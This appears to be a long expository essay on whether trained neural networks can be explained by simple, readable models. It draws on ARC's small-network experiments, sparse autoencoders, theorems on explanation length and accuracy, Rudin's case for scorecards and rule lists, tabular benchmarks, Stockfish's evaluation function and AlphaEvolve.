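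The method checked the network's behaviour region by region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for features instead. One neuron holds the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. A third holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one, and two more hold the same gap for maxima that leave out one earlier number. ARC could describe five of the sixteen neurons this way, but most of the others have too many strong connections. It also couldn't track how the small errors in its descriptions add up.

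As a result, nobody at ARC could estimate the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it, even though testing takes about 45,000 runs to bring the standard error down to a tenth of a percentage point. ARC has made matching this efficiency an open challenge, and says that success on most of its larger models would be a major research breakthrough. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by the organisation's executive director, confirms that finding such explanations is still ARC's main research aim.

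ARC's criterion comes close to directly testing whether one property of a network, its accuracy, is irreducible. If there were no shortcut to finding the accuracy, no method would do better than running the network on examples. ARC conjectures instead that, given suitable advice about the particular network, some method of reasoning from its structure always does at least as well as this sampling. The failure to find a shortcut for the 432-parameter network neither proves nor refutes the conjecture, and relatively few people have searched for one.

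The task certainly doesn't require such an obscure network. A short loop that remembers the two largest numbers solves it perfectly. ARC's hand-built network, which uses the features ARC found, is more accurate than the trained one, although it has 22 neurons instead of 16 and room for 726 weights instead of 432. The trained network may be hard to understand partly because it had to use so few neurons for so many jobs. If so, larger networks might be easier to understand relative to what they do, and ARC's view that understanding these tiny models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models would be too pessimistic.

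### What explanations of large models leave out

Explanations of large models are much less complete. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that OpenAI researchers trained on GPT-4. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites a network's internal numbers as a few active features at a time. When the researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal numbers with the autoencoder's version, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute, so the features had missed some of what GPT-4 had learned.

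In 2025, Anthropic researchers replaced parts of a model with more readable components and traced how these influenced one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that their best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

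The unexplained remainder could be irreducible computation, features too rare for the tools to find, or an artefact of the method. Sparse autoencoders assume that features add together and that few are active at once, so they will miss any structure that doesn't take this form.

### Explanatory Optimism

Interpretability researchers usually assume that the remainder can be understood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state this assumption as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form claims that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, provided it belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour. Understanding, in this sense, may take as long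 as people need and may rely on good explanations, external memory and other tools.

The threat to the principle is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to a model's computation but which nobody can translate into terms humans understand. An unfamiliar concept isn't alien if people can learn it. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and used example positions to teach them to four grandmasters, who then solved more positions of that kind than they had before. The result is encouraging, but four of the world's best players are a small and unusual sample.

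In 2026 Wolfram said that training almost certainly doesn't produce an understandable mechanism, which comes close to denying even the weak principle. In 2025 he described networks as containing millions of unnamed concepts, which is compatible with the principle if people can learn enough of them. Wolfram's view and the principle also conflict less if explanations can be approximate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision, so an explanation could be good enough to steer a model but still far too rough to guarantee what it will do.

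They offer no argument that the principle is true. They call on others to define it formally and try to prove or refute it, and say that a convincing case against the weak form should lead researchers in the field to reconsider their direction. Neither "most" nor "explanatory complexity class" has a precise meaning yet, so no experiment could refute the principle.

Researchers could test Wolfram's premise by replacing a network with their explanation of it and measuring how much of its performance remains. They would also need to check, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require, that the explanation's intermediate steps match the network's. If the remaining share rose as methods improved, and stayed high for larger models and for tasks whose solution nobody knew beforehand, the premise would look increasingly doubtful. If the share stopped rising despite much more effort, that would support the premise.

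Failing to find a simple explanation of a trained network would not prove that it relies on irreducible computation, because a better explanation might still exist. To rule that out, someone would have to show that every faithful account of the network is too long for people to use, or that no method predicts its important properties much faster than running it. Either result would be a lower bound, and theorists have not yet proved the lower bounds they most want even for shallow threshold circuits, a much simpler problem than determining what humans can understand.

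## What mathematics proves about simple explanations and accuracy

Wolfram's third premise is that training cannot reach reducible computations that work as well as the irreducible ones it finds. Several theorems show that simplicity reduces accuracy, which seems to support this premise. But they measure simplicity in different ways, and some measure accuracy by agreement with an existing model instead of performance on the model's task.

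### Short explanations of a given model

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function. For any limit k, the interpretability class contains every function with a program of at most k bits, and the explanation error is the smallest error that any function in the class can achieve:

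$$\mathcal{I}_k=\{g : K(g)\le k\},\qquad \varepsilon_f(k)=\inf_{g\in\mathcal{I}_k}\mathcal{E}(f,g).$$

The error 𝓔 can be either the average disagreement between f and g or their worst disagreement on any input.

Under Rao's complexity gap theorem, a function g differs from f on at least one input if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If g and f agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

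This result makes Rudin's objection to stand-in models precise, but it is weak because a single disagreement among billions of inputs satisfies it. K(f) also depends on the function rather than the size of the network, so a network with billions of parameters has a low K(f) if it computes something simple. And because K ignores running time, a short program that runs rule 30 for a million steps counts as interpretable, which Wolfram would probably dispute.

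Rao also estimates how long an explanation must be. Suppose a model takes d numbers between 0 and 1 and is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. We can approximate the model by dividing the input space into a grid with m cells along each side and recording one output per cell, with an error of at most L√d/(2m). With L = 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, a model with two inputs needs 64 cells, while one with twenty inputs needs about 1.7 × 10²⁷.

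But this is only an upper limit, since many functions have descriptions far shorter than their grids. Rao's lower limit doesn't hold as stated, because it would also apply to constant functions, which a tiny program reproduces exactly. A counting argument does show that for the hardest functions, the length of the explanation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A twenty-dimensional space can be divided into 4²⁰ cells, or about 1.1 trillion, and a function can have a bump of height 0.125 in each cell, pointing up or down. An explanation accurate to within 0.1 must get the direction of every bump right, so for some patterns the shortest explanation takes about 1.1 trillion bits.

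Trained networks may not compute anything like this, because they are biased towards simple functions. Real data also rarely fill the whole space of inputs. Rao points out that if data with 1,000 dimensions lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000.

An explanation can be much shorter if it covers only the neighbourhood of one input. According to Rao's theorem, its length grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the neighbourhood's radius, δ is the allowed error and L limits how fast the output can change. However, the proof works only if r is at most δ/L, and the output then changes so little that a constant approximates it well enough. A rejected loan applicant would learn only that almost identical applicants get almost the same score. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao assumes that a program can return the right value for each small region without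 storing those values, which isn't true in general.

Rao's regulatory impossibility theorem holds that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. Rao argues that an unrestricted model can be arbitrarily complex, so its complexity will eventually exceed what people can understand, and then the gap theorem applies. Rao suggests that the EU's AI Act may therefore contradict itself by requiring high-risk systems to be both accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret.

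This argument assumes that greater ability requires greater complexity, which is close to what someone would have to prove to establish Wolfram's third premise. The assumption isn't always true by Rao's own measure, because a program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation would be short, although no computer could finish running it. The error is also large only if one disagreement counts as complete failure. If the error is averaged over a million equally likely inputs, one wrong yes-or-no answer makes it one in a million, which a regulator might well call negligible.

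### A random table and a one-line rule

There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs, so a yes-or-no function on them can be written as a table with one answer for each input.

Suppose someone fills in the table by tossing a coin. A program could store the first three quarters of the table and answer "no" to everything else. It would take about 786,000 bits and be wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. So Rao's claim that, almost certainly, every program shorter than about 2ⁿ − n bits (1,048,556 here) gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong can't be right.

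Rao's method of proof works for programs of up to about 189,000 bits, or roughly 24,000 characters of text. Any given program has a probability of at most e^(−2ⁿ/8) of matching three quarters of a random table, and there are so few programs of up to that length that none is likely to succeed. Almost certainly, no program of 1,000 bits or fewer gets more than 52% of the answers right.

Parity is a function on the same inputs with a one-line rule: answer "yes" if the number of ones is odd. Yet a decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 1,048,576 leaves to compute it. Changing any bit changes the answer, so every path must test all 20 bits and every input ends at its own leaf. If the tree tests at most 19 bits on each path, its accuracy falls from 100% to exactly 50%, because every path leaves at least one bit untested and half the inputs at each leaf have an odd number of ones.

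If branches of the tree may merge, 39 tests are enough to compute the parity of 20 bits. The first bit needs one test, and each of the other 19 needs two, one for an odd count of 1s so far and one for an even count. A scorecard that adds points for each bit can't compute parity at all, because whether a 1 should raise or lower the score depends on the other bits. So anyone who claims that interpretability reduces accuracy has to specify what form the explanation may take.

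### Restricting what training may produce

Rao starts from a finished model. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, ask instead what happens if a learner may choose only from an interpretable subset of the models it could otherwise use. They don't define interpretability, and assume only that someone can judge whether each model has it. The learner picks the model ĥ that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Its probability of error on new cases, R(ĥ), has two parts:

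$$R(\hat h)=\underbrace{R^\star(\mathcal H)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h)-R^\star(\mathcal H)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

R*(𝓗) is the error of the best model in the permitted class 𝓗. Shrinking the class can't reduce this error and may increase it by removing the best model. But it can reduce the estimation error, because a learner with fewer models to choose from is less likely to find one that fits the training data by luck.

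Suppose a lender's best possible model errs on 20% of loans and its best interpretable model on 22%. Trained on only a few thousand past loans, an unrestricted learner might err on 26% and a learner restricted to interpretable models on 24%. With millions of loans, both would come close to these minimums, and the restriction would raise the error rate by about two percentage points. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that "almost any type of tradeoff" can occur, so reports of interpretable models that lose accuracy don't contradict reports of others that gain it.

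They also give an example in which a readable model exists but is hard to find. The model is a rule that approves an application if it meets every condition on at least one of three lists. No fast algorithm can reliably learn accurate rules of this form from examples, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP. But the same rule can also be written as a long list of requirements, each satisfied by any one of three conditions. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 64,000 possible requirements. A learner can start with all of them and cross out each one that an approved application violates.

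Of the results here, this one bears most directly on Wolfram's third premise, because a readable substitute exists and is exactly as accurate, yet finding it can be intractable. The unreadable form may also need more examples, since the upper bound on how many are enough grows as n³ for the long list, compared with n for the three short ones. The intractability result concerns the worst case, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary training would run into the problem.

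Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study how deep a decision tree must be to approximate a given classifier. They allow the tree to ask any question from a fixed collection that is simple in a technical sense: there is a limit to how many points its questions can separate in every possible way. They prove that exactly one of three things is true:

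- No tree can approximate the classifier to every desired accuracy.
- Trees can approximate it, but no function of the desired accuracy limits how deep they must be.
- Some fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution of the data.

A disk in the plane illustrates all three. If the tree can only test how far a point lies to the left or right, it can't approximate the disk, because it can't tell apart points directly above one another. If it can test which side of any straight line a point lies on, it can approximate the disk, but it needs more and more lines as the data get closer to the edge. If no data fall in a ring just outside the disk, a polygon whose edge runs through the ring separates the two classes perfectly. If the ring's width is a tenth of the disk's radius, an octagon fits, so eight tests are enough.

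Surprisingly, there is nothing in between, such as a depth that has to grow slowly as people demand more accuracy. But the fixed depth can be too large to be useful. Every function of 20 bits, including parity and the random table, has a tree of depth 20 or less, so the theorem puts them all in the most favourable category. Bressan and colleagues also do not address how much data or computation it would take to find the tree.

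### Questions that a restricted form makes easier

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their decisions. In the table, "easy" means an algorithm can answer the question within a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length, and "hard" means such an algorithm would prove P = NP.

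| Question about a decision | Decision trees with merging branches | Scorecards | Networks with several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | easy | easy | hard |
| Do these inputs alone guarantee it? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | hard | easy | hard |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? | easy | hard | hard |

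A lender with a scorecard can find the smallest change that would get an application approved by sorting the inputs by how many points each could add and changing the largest first. No method this simple works for a network with several layers, because the effect of one change can depend on all the others. But one of the questions is hard even for an ordinary decision tree, often the standard example of an interpretable model.

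Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, find a similar mix of easy and hard problems in models that add up a separate function of each input. When every input has only a few possible values, it is easy to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision, but hard to determine whether a particular input ever matters. If the model decides by checking whether the total reaches a threshold, an input worth one point matters only if some combination of the others brings the total to just below that threshold. A computer may have to search a huge number of combinations to find one.

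These results concern the worst case as models grow. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can answer any of these questions by trying all of the roughly one million combinations. The results don't establish whether people would understand the answers, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one. The results also don't compare the models' accuracy. Questions about a scorecard may be easy to answer even if the scorecard is bad at its task.

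### What the refutations of 2026 changed

When the Exponential Time Hypothesis turned out to be false in October 2026, many hardness results lost their basis. Computational Complexity gives the example of cliques, groups of nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other. The hypothesis had implied that finding the largest clique takes exponential time in the number of nodes.

Most of the results above still hold. Those of Rao and of Bressan and colleagues don't rely on unproved assumptions about hardness. The example of the three lists assumes that NP contains problems no fast randomised algorithm can solve, and the hard entries in the table depend on P ≠ NP. Nobody has refuted either assumption. Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT also counts solutions, a task closely related to the counting question in the table, but its known running time still grows faster than any power of n. In *OpenAI's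 claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

One further result now has less support. Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if a certain hierarchy of complexity classes doesn't collapse. Nobody has shown that it does collapse, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was one reason to believe that related problems, such as finding a clique of a given size, are hard in the sense this comparison uses.

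### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Cheng's argument that language models can't be fully explained contains no theorem, but it has the form of a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model.
2. Some set of human-readable rules would then describe its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
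5. So the rules can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules can't capture, and describes this as stronger than Rao's trade-off.

In the argument, "expert system" means both any complete set of readable rules and the programs that engineers wrote in the 1980s. Those programs may have been weak because of the vocabulary of their rules. Computing parity on 20 bits takes 524,288 if-then rules if each rule can only list the values of individual bits, but just one if the rule can refer to the number of ones.

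Cheng's contrast between continuous skill and discrete rules doesn't close this gap. Computers store a model's weights in a finite number of bits, so the running model is already a set of discrete arithmetic rules with all its abilities. Each rule is readable, but there are far too many to take in. The obstacle is therefore their number and organisation, and we can't tell from the history of expert systems how far those could improve.

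Even if no readable set of rules covers everything a model does, one might still cover everything valuable that it does. For example, the rules might capture all of the model's medical advice and miss only how it responds to garbled text.

Cheng also argues that AI can't help, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from fully explaining itself, and a larger model that explained it would need explaining too. But Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, and programmers have long written programs that print their own complete code. People can also check an explanation without understanding whoever produced it. For example, Lean can check the proof behind Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm even though nobody has fully explained the Claude model that discovered it.

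### Complex models and complex tasks

Even where they are sound, Rao's theorems limit how accurately a short explanation can describe a model that is already complex. They don't show that every model with the same ability must be complex. The network that ARC trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers is right 95.3% of the time, while a short loop of code is always right. The loop has an error of 4.7% as an explanation of the network, because it doesn't reproduce the network's mistakes, but replacing the network with the loop would improve accuracy.

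According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Proving that a particular task has this trade-off would require a lower bound on the complexity of every accurate model. The counting argument provides such a bound when the task is to reproduce a random table, but machine learning has no advantage on that task because a network can memorise the answers it has seen but can't use them to predict the rest.

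Some of what language models do probably can't be reduced to a short rule. A model that can correctly give the birth dates of a million people must contain about 15 million bits, because specifying one day in a century takes about 15 bits, and no rule can replace them. Still, an alphabetical directory could hold the same dates, and anyone could look up and correct an entry. Nobody has proved a comparable lower bound for abilities such as translating or giving advice, and doing so would probably require first defining exactly what counts as a good translation or good advice.

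## Models and programs short enough to read

The strictest interpretability constraint is that a person must be able to read the whole model. No theorem shows how much this reduces performance on most real tasks, so researchers have trained readable and unreadable models on the same data and compared them.

### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

The statistician Leo Breiman thought that making a model simple enough to understand usually made it much less accurate. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. His main evidence came from comparing single decision trees with random forests. A random forest combines perhaps 50 or 100 trees, each built with some randomness, and gives the answer that the largest number of trees vote for.

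Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once shown a group of Colorado judges a large tree that predicted delays in criminal trials. The tree identified one district as slow, and he overheard a judge say they had known those people were dragging their feet. Random forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because hardly anyone could trace the votes of a hundred trees. The forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten of his datasets, and it cut the error rate in recognising letters of the alphabet from 12.4% to 3.4%.

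Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman underestimated simple models. His trees came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses one question at a time and never optimises the tree as a whole. A good tree may therefore exist even when CART finds a poor one, and newer algorithms can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. She suspects the only other simple models he had in mind were linear ones, which multiply each input by a fixed weight. In a linear model, every extra year of age changes the score by the same amount, whereas the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off.

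Breiman had heard much the same from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac. Hoadley reported that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data. One of his scorecards slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had trained on the same data. Breiman considered this an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes.

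Breiman's own figures partly support her. On a diabetes dataset, where even the forest was wrong about a quarter of the time, it removed only 4% of the single tree's errors. On the letters, where every example has one right answer, it removed 73%. (The forest also halved the errors on a breast cancer dataset, but it was right about 97% of the time there, so that outcome can't have been very noisy.)

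Rudin also argues that readable models can end up more accurate. Her team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes from messy records, some more than a century old. Rudin reports that the algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed version of the data. But power engineers could read the simple models and point out problems in the data, and correcting those problems improved the predictions significantly.

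### Scorecards and rule lists

A scorecard adds up a few whole-number points. Rudin gives one that estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release:

| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

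A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2 points. The card gives a risk for each score s, and these risks follow the formula

$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-s}}.$$

Two points mean a risk of 73.1%. If the same person were 45, the score would be 0 and the risk 26.9%.

People have written such cards by hand since at least 1928, but an algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the facts and points on this one. Each fact could carry any whole number of points from −10 to 10, so even 20 candidate facts allow 21²⁰ (about 2.8 × 10²⁶) different cards. For a moderate number of facts, RiskSLIM can find the best or nearly the best card within minutes. Rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model is much easier but tends to give less accurate cards.

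A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first one that applies decides the case. CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best possible rule list, minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS produced a list of three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

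*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares such lists with COMPAS. The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested on each part, using lists learned from the other nine. On average, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Results varied by about two percentage points from part to part, so the two were about equally accurate.

This tie is weaker evidence about interpretability than it seems. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner did not keep it secret. CORELS also had the advantage of training on records from the same county as the test, and the test reduced COMPAS's ten-point scale to a yes or no. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones did.

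Both methods were wrong about a third of the time, and both had much higher false positive rates for Black people than for white people. Readable rules make that disparity easier to find and debate, but they don't remove it. A short list also reduces clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and number of prior offences.

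### Additive models

An additive model makes its prediction from a sum of separate functions, one for each input:

$$f(x)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p).$$

A reader can draw each function as a curve and see how much an input contributed to a particular score. The scorecard above is a very simple additive model. Its curve for age has three steps, at +1 up to age 24, 0 from 25 to 39, and −1 from 40. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) allow much more flexible curves. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) explains that they build each curve from many small decision trees that use only one input.

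Rich Caruana and colleagues tested additive models on hospital records in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). One task was to predict which of about 14,000 pneumonia patients would die. They compared models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. The AUC was about 0.858 for an additive model that also included some pairs of inputs, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for a linear model.

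The readable model also showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. Testing the model on the same records could not have exposed this danger, because the pattern was real in those records and made the predictions more accurate.

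*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, using 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 because they represent real prediction tasks. Each has between 500 and 250,000 training examples. Most types of model were tested with their default settings and 200 random ones. Models receive Elo ratings, as chess players do, and a model with a 400-point lead should win about ten comparisons out of eleven. In 2025, EBMs scored 1,292 and the leading neural network scored 1,569, so the network should have beaten them about 83% of the time.

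By late 2026, tabular foundation models led the benchmark by a wide margin. These are transformers trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table, they use its labelled rows as context and predict the missing answers without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists results for 99 methods, including LimiX-2, one of the strongest foundation models, and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees that can each use several inputs. "Gap" is how much lower the best method's error on each dataset was than the listed method's, on average.

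| Method | Rating on 38 classification datasets | Gap | Rating on 13 regression datasets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | 1,929 | 4.1% | 2,269 | 1.0% |
| LightGBM | 1,416 | 19.3% | 1,515 | 10.6% |
| EBM | 1,302 | 22.1% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 32.1% | 435 | 38.7% |

The large gap between linear models and EBMs supports Rudin's view that Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow. LightGBM is the fairest comparison for measuring how much accuracy EBMs lose by being additive, since it also builds on small trees and is not trained in advance. It should beat EBMs on about 66% of classification datasets, where the task is to choose a category, such as default or no default, and 89% of regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, such as a house price. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* describes EBMs as comparable to the leading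 methods of LightGBM's kind, which seems fair for classification but too generous for regression.

The foundation models are a bigger problem for Rudin's argument. She wrote in 2025 that hugely complex neural networks hadn't made a dent in many noisy problems "because they can't". Yet LimiX-2 should now beat EBMs on about 97% of the classification datasets. Her claim could still be true of problems where the margin is too small to matter, because the ratings count a narrow win as much as a large one. The size of the gap is more informative. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.900 on a yes-or-no task, a method with 22% less error has an AUC of 0.922. That difference might matter to a hospital but not to a shop predicting which customers will return.

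Not all of this gap comes from making the model readable. LightGBM is as hard to read as a random forest, and the foundation models have overtaken it too. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), LightGBM doesn't have the best result on any of the 51 datasets. Part of the foundation models' lead must come from their advance training, which neither LightGBM nor EBMs have. But the EBM ratings in the table are for weighted combinations of EBMs with different settings, which are harder to read than a single EBM. In 2025 the default version scored 90 points lower than the combination.

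TabArena also leaves out data in which rows come in groups, such as repeated visits by one patient, or conditions change over time. *Beyond IID* (2026) covers such cases with 142 datasets. It finds that openly available foundation models do well with up to 100,000 training rows, but carefully tuned traditional methods still beat them on larger or grouped data.

### Why noisy data favours simple models

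Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses describe the same events differently. With 30 inputs, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear model, and many of those models may have errors within 1% of the lowest. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He saw the effect as a warning against treating any one model as a true picture of the world.

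Rudin used the observation to challenge Breiman's own dilemma. The Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is close to the best available. If that set is large and varied, some of the models in it are probably simple. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) prove versions of this claim under certain assumptions. Roughly, if every function close to a complicated one is accurate enough, then any smoother function among them is accurate enough too.

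*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why noise should make the Rashomon set large. Random outcomes make a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complicated models more easily fit chance patterns in the training data. Analysts see poor test results and switch to a simpler class of models. Good models make up a larger share of this smaller class, so an even simpler model is more likely to be among them.

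The noisier the outcomes, the less accuracy is lost by using a simpler model. Suppose that a lender's complicated model and its scorecard disagree about 10% of applicants, and that the complicated model always makes the better prediction. If each of those applicants has a 45% chance of defaulting, the complicated model predicts that they will repay and is wrong 45% of the time, while the scorecard predicts default and is wrong 55% of the time. Over all applicants, the scorecard's error rate is only one percentage point higher. If the outcomes were certain, the difference would be ten points.

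The argument doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular dataset. Semenova and colleagues don't settle how to tell in practice whether a Rashomon set is large, though they suggest that similar results from many different algorithms are a clue. Finding the simple model can also take a lot of computation. The simpler class also has to be able to approximate the complicated one, and a scorecard can't approximate parity, however noisy the data are.

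*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives an example that the theory doesn't cover, in which a complicated function produces the outcomes without noise. Rudin classes image recognition and language as noise-free (a picture of a chair, for example, always contains a chair) and accepts that enormous neural networks dominate both.

This explanation fits images better than language. The usual training task for language models is very noisy, because many different words could come next in most sentences. Short models still do badly at it, so noise alone isn't enough to make them competitive. They seem to lack inputs that are meaningful individually. A prior arrest is informative about a person by itself, but the brightness of one pixel is almost useless for telling whether a photograph contains a chair. The same is true of a single air-pressure measurement in a recording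 of speech. An additive model with one curve per pixel would fail because the information is in how the pixels combine.

Researchers can still make part of an image model readable. Rudin describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the network it was built from. But the earlier layers that compute the similarities are still an ordinary neural network, so a person can read only the last step.

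### Replacing a readable evaluation in chess

Chess offers a nearly controlled comparison between handwritten rules and a neural network. The free program Stockfish looks ahead through millions of positions and uses an evaluation function to estimate who is winning in them. Until 2020, this function was a sum of handwritten terms for ideas such as material, king safety and passed pawns. In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that could replace this function, and kept the search.

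The developers reported that the change gained 93 Elo points in 60,000 fast games on one processor thread, and 89 points in 40,000 games on eight threads. A 93-point Elo lead corresponds to a score of about 63%, counting draws as half a win. Stockfish 12, released that September, used the network by default. According to its release notes, it typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against Stockfish 11, though that figure includes other improvements.

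The gain is more impressive because the network was slower, so the program had time to examine fewer positions. But the network learned from millions of positions already scored by moderately deep searches, so it could absorb some of what looking ahead reveals. The hand-written function scored each position using only terms that people had thought of.

Stockfish was weaker against other programs with the readable evaluation, but it still played far better than any human. The readable evaluation made only one part of the program understandable, and the moves were still hard to explain because they depended on a search through millions of positions.

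The developers removed the hand-written function in version 16.1, released in February 2024. By then it made up about a quarter of the code and added only about 2 Elo points. But they had stopped improving it in 2020, so its final contribution doesn't show how good a readable evaluation could have been.

### Readable programs as the product of learning

An opaque system can also produce a readable one. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. The finished program runs without the language models, which remain opaque.

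Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how its data centres assign jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are still partly idle, or the reverse, and the leftover capacity is then useless. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for ranking the machines that could take a job:

$$\text{score}=-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

where c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score.

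Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free, so c is still 0.5 but m is 0.125, and the score is −4.875. The job goes to the first machine, whose remaining capacity stays balanced. On the second, it would leave 56 gigabytes of memory with only 2 processors to use it. The first machine scores higher because of the two fractions in the formula, whose sum is smallest when c and m are equal.

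Google DeepMind's white paper on AlphaEvolve (2025) says that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google chose it over a method based on deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the assignments by trial and error. The paper says the rule performed better and was also easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. At least on this task, Google lost no measured performance by choosing the readable solution. But Google couldn't tell from reading the rule how much capacity it would save across a fleet of machines, and had to find out through simulation and measurement.

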